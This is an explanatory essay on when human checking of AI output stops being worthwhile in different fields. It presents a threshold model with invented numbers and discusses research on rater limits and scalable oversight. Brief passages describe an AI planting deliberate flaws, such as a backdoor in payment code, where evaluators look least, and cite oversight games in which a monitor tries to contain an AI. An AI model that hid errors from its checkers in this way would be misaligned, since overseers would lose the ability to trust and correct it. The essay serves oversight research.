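# Shared human cognitive limits and whether oversight of AI fails in many fields at once

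## One broad failure of human checking or many separate ones

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), people check what AI systems produce, either to train the systems or to decide whether to accept their work. Checking gets harder as the work gets longer and more complex. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues give this as the reason people increasingly struggle to verify AI outputs and to give useful feedback on them. At some point, checking may no longer be worth doing. That point could arrive in most fields at about the same time, because all human checkers share the same basic cognitive limits. Or it could arrive field by field, because checkers know different things and AI is much better at some work than at other work.

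### Where human judgement comes in

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models on human judgements. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three steps. First, people rate samples of a model's output, often by picking the better of two answers. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those ratings. Finally, they adjust the original model until its outputs score well with the reward model. The reward model learns what people approve of, which is close to what is correct only as long as people can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. If raters tend to miss a certain kind of mistake, RLHF won't train the system to avoid it.

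People judge AI output again after training, such as when a lawyer reads an AI-drafted brief before filing it or a programmer reviews AI-written code before it goes live. A mistake missed at this stage does its damage in one place, while one missed during training can teach the system to repeat it. The evaluator is the person who does the checking, whether during training or after it.

What the evaluator faces is uneven. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call AI capabilities jagged when they spike far above human level in some tasks and sink below it in others. The comparison with people is part of the definition. Humans have uneven skills too, so a model with the same peaks and valleys as the human population would count as smooth. (Morris and colleagues also propose a jaggedness index, which puts the spread into one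 number.)

AI models are currently unusually strong at research-level mathematics. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later reached about 75%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 beat it by 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Models are much weaker at designing new tests for AI systems. The evaluation organisation METR gave them this task for its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

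Weaknesses in AI models used to be easier to spot. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* reports a Stanford finding that a leading model read clock faces correctly about 50% of the time, against roughly 90% for people, and anyone can see when a clock reading is wrong. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) tried a newer model on a range of hard jobs and found that its weaknesses were now mostly in taste and judgement, and that the model did not detect them itself. Such weaknesses give an evaluator much less warning. Morris and colleagues add that a user who has seen what a model does best may overestimate its other abilities, which contributes to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and neglect evidence against it.

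### What counts as failure

Here, oversight failure means the point at which human checking in a field no longer improves on accepting the AI's output. It is easy to confuse with a fall in the catch rate, which is the share of errors an evaluator finds. Either can happen without the other, as some invented numbers show.

Suppose an AI report makes 100 claims and 10 of them are wrong. An evaluator catches 6 of the 10 errors, a catch rate of 60%, but also "corrects" 3 claims that were right. Checking has helped, because the report now has 7 errors instead of 10. Now suppose a better model writes the report and only 2 claims are wrong. If the evaluator still catches 60% of errors and makes 3 needless corrections, checking removes 1.2 errors on average and adds 3. The report ends up with 3.8 errors instead of the 2 it would have had unchecked, so oversight has failed even though the catch rate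 is the same.

Conversely, an evaluator whose catch rate drops from 60% to 20%, but who never spoils a correct claim, still reduces the errors in the first report from 10 to 8. This evaluator is much worse than before but still better than none, if the evaluator's time is cheap. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on using AI to discover knowledge, models a checker using three separate quantities, which are the rate at which valid items pass, the rate at which invalid items pass, and a cost per item that may grow faster than the item's length. The catch rate is one minus the second rate. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on all three quantities and on the initial number of errors.

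The catch rate matters because an average can hide the one error that matters most. If an AI system plants a back door in a payment program, and a programmer fixes eleven ordinary bugs but misses the back door, the program is better than if it had been accepted unchecked, but the bank still loses its money. A system that plants errors deliberately can also put them where evaluators look least, so a catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes will overstate how often evaluators catch planted ones.

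Something like this can happen without any intent. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that training a system for human approval concentrates its remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Total errors could then fall while reviewers catch a smaller share of those that remain. That is fine for a holiday itinerary but bad when the output is a judgement that a powerful AI system is safe to deploy, which is the case that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

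### Four limits that every evaluator shares

A doctor, a lawyer and a programmer might each have 20 minutes to check a 60-page AI report in their own field: a treatment plan for a patient with several illnesses, a review of a merger contract, and a design for a payment system. All three would face the same four limits, which are domain-general, meaning they apply whatever the subject.

- **Time.** Twenty minutes for 60 pages is 20 seconds a page, in any profession.
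- **Attention.** Concentration sags, and by page 45 all three are probably skimming.
- **Working memory.** People can hold only a little in mind at once. The doctor has to connect a kidney result on page 8 with a dose on page 41, the lawyer a definition with a distant exception to it, the programmer a rounding rule in one file with a currency conversion in another.
- **Susceptibility to fluent argument.** A wrong paragraph in confident, well-organised prose reads much like a right one.

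Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, gave several reasons why people asked to judge AI behaviour will sometimes get it wrong, including cognitive and ethical biases, missing domain knowledge, and limited cognitive capacity. The last means that some questions take more computation than a person can manage, especially in a short time. Casper and colleagues (2023) listed four more specific problems. Raters make simple mistakes through limited time, attention or care, they often see only part of the situation, they judge hard tasks badly, and confident text misleads them. They regard the first two problems as fixable within RLHF and the last two as fundamental. They also cite a study in which people checking AI-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with unlimited time, which suggests that giving evaluators more time is not enough.

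Neither list was designed to show when oversight fails. Missing medical knowledge appears alongside mind-wandering, with no indication of which limit causes failure first or whether it does so in every field at once. The debate about timing is mostly implicit in the literature, and both positions below are reconstructed from work on related questions.

### The case for a broad wave

A broad wave is oversight failure in many fields within a short period. The clearest picture of it comes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023), which included a graph of AI progress and task difficulty. As AI progresses, it can handle harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate "doesn't scale with AI progress". Leike expected RLHF to start failing around the point where the two lines cross. The graph has a single line for humans,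 so there is only one crossing. Leike was not making a claim about medicine versus law, and the talk was about scalable oversight, methods that use AI help to let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Still, anyone who reasons from the graph has assumed a broad wave, perhaps without noticing.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a similar argument in economic terms in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. The cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result is "biologically bottlenecked" because it depends on human time and experience. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore keeps widening.

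Experts can apply their knowledge only to what they read and remember in the same 20 minutes. The doctor will recognise the wrong dose only if she reads page 41 with the kidney result still in mind. The same general-purpose model may have written all three reports. When a new version writes twice as much in smoother prose, the doctor, the lawyer and the programmer all get longer, smoother reports in the same week. This is a shared load, a demand on evaluators that grows in all fields together. If AI varies across fields mainly in how often it is right, and its output is about equally long and fluent in all of them, jagged capabilities offer less protection than one might hope.

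Time pressure could also make the change abrupt. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can do a job by hand, delegate it and check, or delegate it without checking. When the time budget shrinks, some workers who would have avoided AI switch directly to unchecked delegation, because they no longer have time to do the job by hand and checking was never attractive to them. If employers in many fields cut time budgets at once because of the same AI release, many evaluators could stop checking together.

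### The case for staggered failure

Staggered failure is oversight failure that reaches different fields at clearly different times. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that what an evaluator can certify depends on which distinctions the evaluator can draw. If two outputs look identical to an evaluator, being more careful won't help the evaluator tell the good one from the bad one. But training teaches people to draw such distinctions. A doctor, for example, may see clear differences between two heart traces that look the same to a lawyer. The result therefore supports simultaneous failure across fields less than it first seems to.

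If the reports were swapped and the lawyer got the treatment plan, the lawyer would have the same 20 minutes and the same working memory as the doctor, but would very likely approve the wrong dose. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) makes the general point that non-specialists cannot reliably say whether health advice is clinically appropriate or whether an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound. The difference between the doctor's performance and the lawyer's on the same medical report is the specialist margin, the extra checking ability that comes from knowing the field. Knowledge may also loosen the shared limits, since a doctor has some idea which of the 60 pages need more than 20 seconds.

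Experts who can't identify the right answer can still help check an AI system by ruling out wrong ones. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) starts from the observation that the best experts know one narrow area. A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's disease but still be sure that it isn't a heart disease. The paper shows that such rejections are enough to estimate how accurate an AI system is on multiple-choice questions. With K options, and a ruled-out option drawn at random from the wrong ones, accuracy is (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where q is the share of questions on which the AI avoided the ruled-out option. With four options and q at 90%, accuracy is 70%. At that accuracy, it takes nearly four times as many rejections as full answers to get an equally precise estimate. The method also needs specialists for each of the options,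 and work that crosses several fields could become too hard for each of them alone well before it becomes too hard for them as a group.

The other half of the staggered case is that AI strains some fields more than others. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models occupations in which machines can do some share of the checking and people must do the rest. If machines can do 20% and there are enough people for half of the remainder, 60% of the output gets checked. An occupation that needs more human effort per item runs out of capacity at a lower volume of output, even if its evaluators know as much as those in other fields. I think this is the most serious problem for the broad wave, because a shared limit is not enough to produce one. The fields must also place similar demands on that limit, and they don't seem to. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) contrasts healthcare, where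 checking AI text takes a lot of work, with software engineering, where repeatable automated tests do much of the checking.

Oversight may fail first where AI is weaker, because AI is often strongest where its work is easiest to check. According to Newsroom America's account of the METR results, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Bowkis and colleagues make the related point that later work corrects mistakes well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology.

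Irving and Askell came closest to asking the timing question directly when they discussed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue and a human judge picks the winner. They guessed that debate works only when judges are above some threshold of ability. They acknowledged that this threshold might differ widely between questions, and listed as an open problem whether skill at judging carries over from one domain to another. Oversight would be more likely to fail in many fields at once, rather than at different times, if the same threshold applied to every kind of question.

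### What each view predicts

| What to look at | If shared limits bind | If specialist knowledge binds |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time for evaluators | Catch rates rise in every field | Specialists gain, outsiders gain little |
| Specialists against outsiders on the same material | Small difference | Large difference |
| Longer and more fluent AI reports | Catch rates fall together | Catch rates fall at different rates |
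| Order in which fields fail | Close together, in no order that knowledge explains | Fields with a small specialist margin go first, for a given level of AI skill |

The first row needs careful interpretation because more time would help the doctor on either view. A finding that experts do better with more time therefore does very little to show which view is right. Giving the lawyer more time with the medical report is a better test. If the lawyer does as well as the doctor after two hours, the obstacle was time, but if the lawyer still can't follow the report, it was a lack of knowledge.

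The last row has a different complication, which is that the order in which fields fail doesn't determine how much time separates the failures. Scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from under 10% to above 75% within months. At that speed, two fields could fail in the same year even if their evaluators stop being able to check AI's work at quite different levels of AI skill. Knowledge would have determined which field failed first, but people living through it would see what looked like one broad failure.

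## A threshold model of when checking fails in each field

A small model lets us vary evaluators' limits and the demands of AI work separately and see how each affects the dates when checking fails. The model is an illustration that no published work proposes in this form. Its numbers for each field are invented, so it can show the assumptions each view requires but not which view is right.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison between oversight demand, which is how much oversight AI research needs, and oversight capacity, which covers both understanding the research and having the people and tools to control it. The paper adds that capacity can go unused because an organisation may skip checking to save money. Its framework covers one field and has no equations. The model below puts numbers on the same comparison and applies it to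 several fields.

### Demand and capacity

Suppose a single score measures how demanding AI work is to check. In any field, the score at time t is g(t) + j.

- **g(t)** is the part that rises in all fields together as AI improves. It starts at zero and grows by r points a year, so g(t) = r × t.
- **j** is the AI's relative strength in the field. It is positive where the AI is better than its own average and negative where it is worse.

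Evaluators in the field can handle work that scores up to c + s.

- **c** is the checking ability that evaluators in all fields have in common.
- **s** is the specialist margin, which differs by field.

Oversight fails when demand catches up with capacity, which is when r × t + j = c + s. Rearranging gives the date:

**t = (c + s − j) / r**

Only s and j differ between fields, so any gap between two fields' failure dates has to come from them.

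Points here refer to the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, merges many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. The examples below therefore use r = 14.

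A point on the index means little by itself, since Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. But when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of software task that a model could complete. At that rate, if length were all that made checking hard, a specialist margin of 14 points would let a specialist check tasks about seven times as long as an outsider could. Epoch's scores for single domains also illustrate j. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160, so its j in mathematics would be 5.

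Using an index of AI skill to stand for the demand on checkers is a big assumption. Better models make fewer mistakes, and Chan and colleagues list this among the things that could reduce the need for oversight. *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on governing AI output where mistakes are costly, gives two reasons why demand could rise anyway. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss rare errors disproportionately often, so the mistakes that remain in very accurate work are expensive to find. The amount of work can also grow faster than accuracy improves. Suppose a review agency wrongly approves 10 harmful applications out of 1,000. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, the agency wrongly approves 15 out of 3,000. Each review is more accurate, but more harm gets through. (The agency's checking hasn't failed in the sense used here, since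 approving everything would be worse still.)

The specialist margin, s, has firmer support. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, argues that judging whether an exponential or a logistic law better describes a growth process takes about as much competence as doing the modelling, and often more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid. The paper makes an exception for work that is easy to check. If anyone can run the check, a specialist has little advantage, so s is small. An easy check also makes the work less demanding for everybody, which the model must represent as a lower j. Otherwise it would wrongly predict that fields with easy checks fail early.

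### Four fields with invented numbers

Let c be 14, and give four fields the following values.

| Field | AI's relative strength (j) | Specialist margin (s) | Capacity (c + s) | Year of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 14 | 14 | 28 | 1 |
| Medicine | 0 | 28 | 42 | 3 |
| Law | 0 | 14 | 28 | 2 |
| History | −14 | 0 | 14 | 2 |

Programmers have the same margin as lawyers, but their checking fails a year earlier because the AI is stronger at programming. Historians have no margin, but their checking lasts as long as the lawyers' because the AI is weak at history.

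The usual measure of how spread out the dates are is their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. From the formula for t, it is:

**Var(t) = (Var s + Var j − 2 Cov(s, j)) / r²**

In the example, Var s and Var j are both 98 and the covariance is 49, so the variance is (98 + 98 − 98) / 196, or 0.5. The standard deviation is about 0.7 years.

Var s is larger when specialists' advantage over outsiders varies more between fields, and Var j is larger when the AI's ability is more uneven across fields. An increase in either variance spreads out the dates at which checking fails in different fields.

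**Cov(s, j)** measures whether specialist margins are largest in the fields where the AI is strongest. If they are, the two differences partly cancel and the dates move closer together. This is plausible for some fields, because quick feedback and plenty of worked examples help both people and AI systems learn. In the table, programming has both a larger specialist margin and a stronger AI than history does. If the two fields swap specialist margins, the dates for the four fields become 0, 3, 2 and 3, where 0 means that checking has failed at the start, and the variance triples to 1.5. If margins matched the AI's strength exactly in every field, which is unlikely, all fields would fail together even with large differences in expertise.

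**r²** is in the denominator, so faster progress shrinks the spread, whatever caused it.

The common ability c doesn't appear in the variance. If c fell from 14 to 0, every field would fail one year sooner. A weakness that lowers everyone's ability by the same amount therefore makes the failures start sooner but doesn't change how close together they are.

### A shared limit and a shared load

So far, capacity has been the common ability, c, plus the specialist's whole margin, s. A limit can also be shared in a stronger sense, as a ceiling that expertise doesn't raise. For example, a doctor who knows everything about kidneys may still be unable to connect more facts at once than anybody else. Capacity is then c + s or the ceiling, whichever is lower.

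Suppose the ceiling is 14. All four groups of evaluators can then handle exactly 14 points, so their specialist margins make no difference. The failure dates become 0 for programming, 1 for medicine, 1 for law and 2 for history. Failure comes sooner in three of the four fields, but the dates are as spread out as before, with two years between the first and the last and a variance of 0.5.

The variance stays exactly the same only because of the numbers used here. Differences in specialist margin spread the dates apart, while the covariance brought them closer together, and the ceiling removes both effects. A ceiling low enough to cancel every margin brings the dates closer together only if Var s is more than twice the covariance. If specialist margins had mainly been compensating for the AI's strengths, such a ceiling would spread the failures out.

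The remaining differences come from the work itself, because the AI is still better at programming than at history. Setting j to 0 in every field removes these differences by making AI work equally demanding in all four fields at any given time. With the ceiling still at 14, every field then fails at year 1.

A shared load can't produce this result without the ceiling. If we restore the specialists' margins and keep j at 0, checking fails at dates 2, 3, 2 and 1.

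| | Programming | Medicine | Law | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shared | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Shared limit only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shared load only | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Shared limit and shared load | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Leike's graph has a single line for human evaluation, which assumes both a shared limit in the people doing the checking and a shared load in the work they receive, as in the bottom row of the table. Evidence that doctors and lawyers have the same working memory supports only the shared limit. Supporting the shared load requires evidence that AI work gets harder to check at the same rate in medicine as in law.

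Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) make a threshold argument about software teams in *The Responsibility Vacuum*. They compare G, the rate at which AI agents produce decisions that need approval, with H, the rate at which a person can meaningfully check them. Once G exceeds H by some factor, reviewers have too little time to understand each decision. They keep approving changes, but they rely on signals such as passing automated tests. Romanchuk and Bondar say that capacity "is not a function of expertise alone" because it also depends on time, access and attention, so theirs is an argument about shared limits.

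But the critical factor depends on how complex the decisions are, how expert the reviewers are and what tools they have, and all three can differ by field. Suppose AI output doubles every year everywhere. A field whose reviewers could cope with four times the present volume would fail after two years, and one whose reviewers could cope with sixteen times the volume would fail after four. Every field eventually fails, as Romanchuk and Bondar's argument implies, but two years apart. (In logarithms, this is the threshold model again, with volume as the demand.)

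Romanchuk and Bondar also give a reason to think that automated tests may protect programming less than one might expect. More tests give reviewers more passing results to rely on, so they read less of the code in the same amount of time. In the model, this would reduce the evaluators' capacity and cancel part of the benefit of having an easy check.

The order in which checking fails also helps distinguish a shared limit from a shared load. With only a shared limit, the order depends solely on the AI's relative strength in each field, so programming fails first and history last. History fails first and medicine last if there is only a shared load, because then only the specialist margin matters. If historians could still check the AI after experts in the other fields no longer could, that would therefore be evidence for a shared limit, provided that the AI really is weaker at history. Experiments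 are needed to test whether experts escape such a limit.

A looser ceiling can make failures cluster more than a tighter one. With the ceiling at 28 and the original values of j, only the doctors are affected, because only they could handle more than 28. The failure dates become 1, 2, 2 and 2, so three of the four fields fail together even though the AI is still jagged. Tightening the ceiling to 14 spreads the failures out again. A shared limit can therefore make some fields fail together by lowering capacity in those that would have lasted longest. All the fields fail at about the same time only if they share both a limit and a load, unless the numbers happen to coincide or AI progress is so fast that any spread is short.

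### How speed shortens the spread

Doubling r halves the time until checking fails in each field, and so halves the gaps between those times. With r = 28, checking fails in the original four fields after 0.5, 1.5, 1 and 1 years. The gap between the first and last failures falls from two years to one, and the variance falls from 0.5 to 0.125.

This has arguably happened once already. At the 6 points a year that Epoch found for models without reasoning, checking would fail in programming after 2.3 years and in medicine after 7, a gap of 4.7 years. At 14 points a year, the gap is 2 years. Both cases assume the same evaluators, specialist margins and relative strengths of the AI.

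In general, the time between the first and last failure is the range of s − j divided by r. In the example the range is 28 points, so r would have to be at least 28 for all four fields to fail within a year of each other, and at least 112, eight times the recent trend, for them to fail within three months. Smaller differences between fields could have the same effect, and the differences invented here may well be too large. If the range were 3.5 points, all four fields would fail within three months of each other at the present rate of progress. The actual size of j can be measured, and it matters as much as the speed of progress.

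Progress also comes in steps. In Epoch's data, the largest step between successive record-holding reasoning models was about 6 points, from OpenAI's o1-mini to its o1 in late 2024. If demand on evaluators followed the index exactly, a single release could cause two fields less than 6 points apart to fail. Programming and medicine are 28 points apart in the example, so one 6-point step could not take both from safe to failed.

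Progress could also speed up after the first failure. Suppose r is 14 for the first year, programming fails at the end of that year, and r then doubles to 28. From that point, law and history need 14 more points of general progress, so they fail at year 1.5. Medicine needs 28 more points from the same point, so it fails at year 2 instead of year 3. A forecast based on the first year's rate would have overestimated how long the remaining fields would take to fail.

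This affects how useful an early failure is as a warning. Chan and colleagues note that institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and that they may not speed up when AI does. Suppose a hospital needs 18 months to redesign how it checks AI treatment plans, and starts the day checking fails in programming. It finishes in time if r is 14, but if r is 28, checking in medicine fails six months before the hospital is ready. The later fields benefit from staggered failure only if the gaps are longer than the time they need to respond.

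### When specialist margins don't stay fixed

The threshold model holds each specialist margin constant, which is probably too generous. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff work alongside an automated checker. The better the checker is, the less extra human skill adds while the checker is working, so the organisation spends less on keeping people in practice.

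The model's numerical illustration shows how large this effect could be. With a less informative automated checker, people and machine together find 86.8% of errors, and the staff still find 75.0% when the machine first breaks down. With a more informative one, detection rises to 99.3%, but the organisation gives staff no routine practice, and detection falls to 21.5% when the machine breaks down. These figures come from solving the model for chosen values, so they aren't a forecast for any real workplace, but they show that a sensible organisation could deliberately let expertise decline.

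Suppose we add a simple version of this to the threshold model, with specialist margins shrinking by 7 points a year in every field that has one. In those fields, demand rises by 14 points a year while capacity falls by 7, so the distance between them closes at 21 points a year. Checking then fails in programming after 0.7 years, in law after 1.3 and in medicine after 2. It still fails in history after 2 years, because history has no specialist margin to lose. The gap between the first and last field shrinks from 2 years to 1.3, without a ceiling or faster AI progress. Decay can't remove the gap completely, because the AI would still be better at programming than at history even with no specialist margins left.

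Rebuilding expertise after the first failure would be slow. In another of Gan and Gan's examples, new training takes four periods to have any effect and staff lose 10% of their skill each period. To have 1 unit of skill just before the training takes effect, the organisation must start with about 1.37 units.

High wages can also cancel a specialist margin. Catalini and colleagues calculate the cost of verifying a task as the expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes to learn whether the task went well, divided by the expert's experience. More experience makes checking faster, but it also raises the wage. If one expert checks twice as fast as another and charges three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more. An employer may then stop paying for checks that the expert is able to do.

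The same equations also weaken their argument for a broad wave of failures. Some tasks start out much harder to automate than others, and the speed of feedback also varies widely. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good investment. Tasks therefore become cheap to automate at different times, and people can afford to check only some of them. The economy-wide gap between automation and verification can widen steadily while checking fails in individual fields years apart.

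In their equation, the cost of verification doesn't depend directly on how capable the AI is. A task becomes dangerous when AI gets cheap enough to take it over but checking it has never been affordable. In the threshold model, by contrast, evaluators check AI work successfully for a while and then fall behind. Both could happen in the same economy, but in the first case there is no period of successful checking, and a steady record of past catch rates would give no warning.

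### A measured version with AI overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured something close to the two sides of the threshold model. They had language models of different abilities play four games against each other, with one side as the overseer and the other as the system it was supposed to keep in check. Each model played both roles and received a separate rating for each, because a model might be much better at one than the other.

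The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of winning. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the overseen system's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

**p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))**

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance. An overseer rated 400 points lower has a chance of 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues then asked how a model's rating in each game depends on its general ability. For general ability they used Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people voting for the better of two answers. They proposed a line with two flat ends and a slope between them. If x is the general rating and E is the rating in the game:

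- E = E₁ when x is at or below x₁
- E = E₁ + α(x − x₁) when x is between x₁ and x₂
- E = E₂ when x is at or above x₂

Below x₁, a model is too weak to play the game. Between x₁ and x₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill at the game. If α is 0.5, a model that gains 100 points of general ability gains 50 in the game. Above x₂, more general ability adds no further skill. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one has more general ability. Engels and colleagues found all three ranges in a simple counting game before studying their four main games.

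The slopes differed a lot between those games. The table's last column gives the success rate that *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* reports for an overseer facing a system 400 points stronger in general ability.

| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Overseen system's rating as general ability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia, in which a group tries to identify a hidden opponent | Rises, more steeply than the opponent's | Rises | 13.5% |
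| Debate, in which a judge decides which side is right | Rises | Roughly flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code, in which a reviewer looks for a planted flaw in a program | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames, in which a monitor tries to contain an AI at a fictional company | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The threshold model assumes that AI work becomes more demanding at the same rate r in every field. These results suggest that each field should have its own slope α, which makes the failure date (c + s − j) / (α × r). Two fields with the same ceiling of 14 and j = 0 previously failed together at year 1. If α is 1 in the first field and 0.5 in the second, the first still fails at year 1 but the second fails at year 2. A load is therefore fully shared only if it starts at the same level and grows at the same rate in each field.

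Because of the flat stretch at the top, the AI's skill at a task may level off before it reaches the limit of what evaluators can handle. If it does, oversight in that field never fails, a possibility that neither view of the timing question includes.

For human checkers, the column for the overseen system matters more, because people don't improve when a new model comes out. As AI improved, a fixed overseer would do worse and worse at Backdoor Code but about as well as before at Debate. The pattern could also change within a game, depending on the material. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the lines for debaters and judges were both mostly flat.

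The steep line in Backdoor Code is also less alarming than it looks. Stronger models did better because they more often wrote programs that met the game's basic requirements. Among programs that met them, a given overseer was no less likely to catch a stronger model's than a weaker model's.

Engels and colleagues calculated the success rates for a chain of overseers, not for one overseer checking one much stronger system. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and so on up to the target. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so three steps with an 80% chance each give only a 51% chance overall. The rates in the table are for the number of steps that works best.

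Debate's lead over the other games also comes partly from its rules. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so debate's 51.7% is close to chance. The 400-point gap is also wider than any that Engels and colleagues tested. Their models' general ratings spanned 274 points, from 1103 for the weakest to 1377 for the strongest, a version of GPT-4o. The success rates therefore hold only if the fitted lines continue beyond the data and models from early 2025 are a good guide to much stronger ones. The differences in slope are better evidence for staggered failure than the differences in success rate.

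All the players were AI models, so the experiment didn't test human limits. An AI overseer doesn't get tired partway through a long document, and one that is good at one game tends to be good at others. The results are relevant to how quickly the load grows in different tasks, but they can't show whether doctors, lawyers and programmers all have the same limit. Even for AI overseers, general ability may be a poor predictor of oversight performance in some settings, since *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine AI monitors and detected no link between their capability and how far they fell short.

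## Measurements of how unevenly AI capabilities rise

In the threshold model, whether AI's skills all improve at the same pace and how far apart they are at any one time both affect when checking fails. Several groups have measured one or the other, though none was studying oversight. They mostly agree that AI gets better at nearly everything at once. They agree much less about the gaps between skills, because those depend on which tests researchers choose and which people they compare AI with.

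### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues compare a model with people one task at a time. They subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how much people differ from each other on that task. The result is called a z-score. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across N tasks:

**z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation**

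**J = √[ Σ(z − mean z)² / N ]**

A model that beats the average person by two standard deviations at everything and a model that trails by two at everything both have an index of 0. Morris and colleagues suggest capping the z-scores, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result can't dominate the index. With that cap, scores 3 and 30 standard deviations above the human average count the same, which hides how far an AI has surpassed people.

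Their worked example uses two Google models and two tests, a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics, out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

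With two tasks, the standard deviation is half the gap between the z-scores. The gap is 3.01 for the older model and 1.82 for the newer one, so the standard deviations are 1.50 and 0.91. The newer model is smoother because it improved by about 1.5 standard deviations on the puzzles but only 0.3 in mathematics.

Gemini 3 Pro had very little room to improve in mathematics, because its z-score was already 2.29 and a perfect AIME paper gives 2.50. A perfect score on the puzzles gives 1.57. A model with full marks on both tests would therefore have an index of 0.47, so models that approach full marks will look more even, even if their abilities on harder problems are becoming more uneven. Some models have nearly reached full marks on the puzzles. ARC Prize's *Results*, the leaderboard of the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, lists models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with scores of 98.5%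 on ARC-AGI-1.

The human average in mathematics also comes from experts, while the puzzle average comes from ordinary people. Ordinary adults would do much worse on AIME, so comparing the model with them would raise its z-score in mathematics and make the model look more jagged.

Morris and colleagues used the example only to show the method and left the measurement of real models to later research. An index built from dozens of tasks could help answer the timing question because it compares AI with people, as does the formula for the variance of failure dates. But it would compare AI with people doing the task, while oversight depends on how well people can check AI's work.

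### One general ability or many that rise together

Epoch AI ranked models against each other, rather than against people, on 17 benchmarks. It then calculated the rank correlation for each pair of benchmarks, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on benchmarks in other categories nearly as well as on those in the same category.

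These correlations are probably too high because, as Epoch AI itself points out, the models compared differ widely in ability. METR's test of how long a task AI can complete, for example, has results for models ranging from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank Opus 4.5 higher.

An invented example with six models, two each from 2020, 2023 and 2026, shows how strong this effect can be. One benchmark ranks them from 1 to 6 in order of release. A second benchmark swaps the two models within each year, so the ranks are 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5. The benchmarks disagree about which model is better in each year, but their rank correlation is 0.83. Some of Epoch AI's pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common, so a few old models could change the correlation a lot.

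This is a serious problem for testing whether skill in one area carries over to another, but it matters less for predicting when oversight would fail. If newer models are better at everything, evaluators in every field face stronger AI each year, whatever the reason for the improvement.

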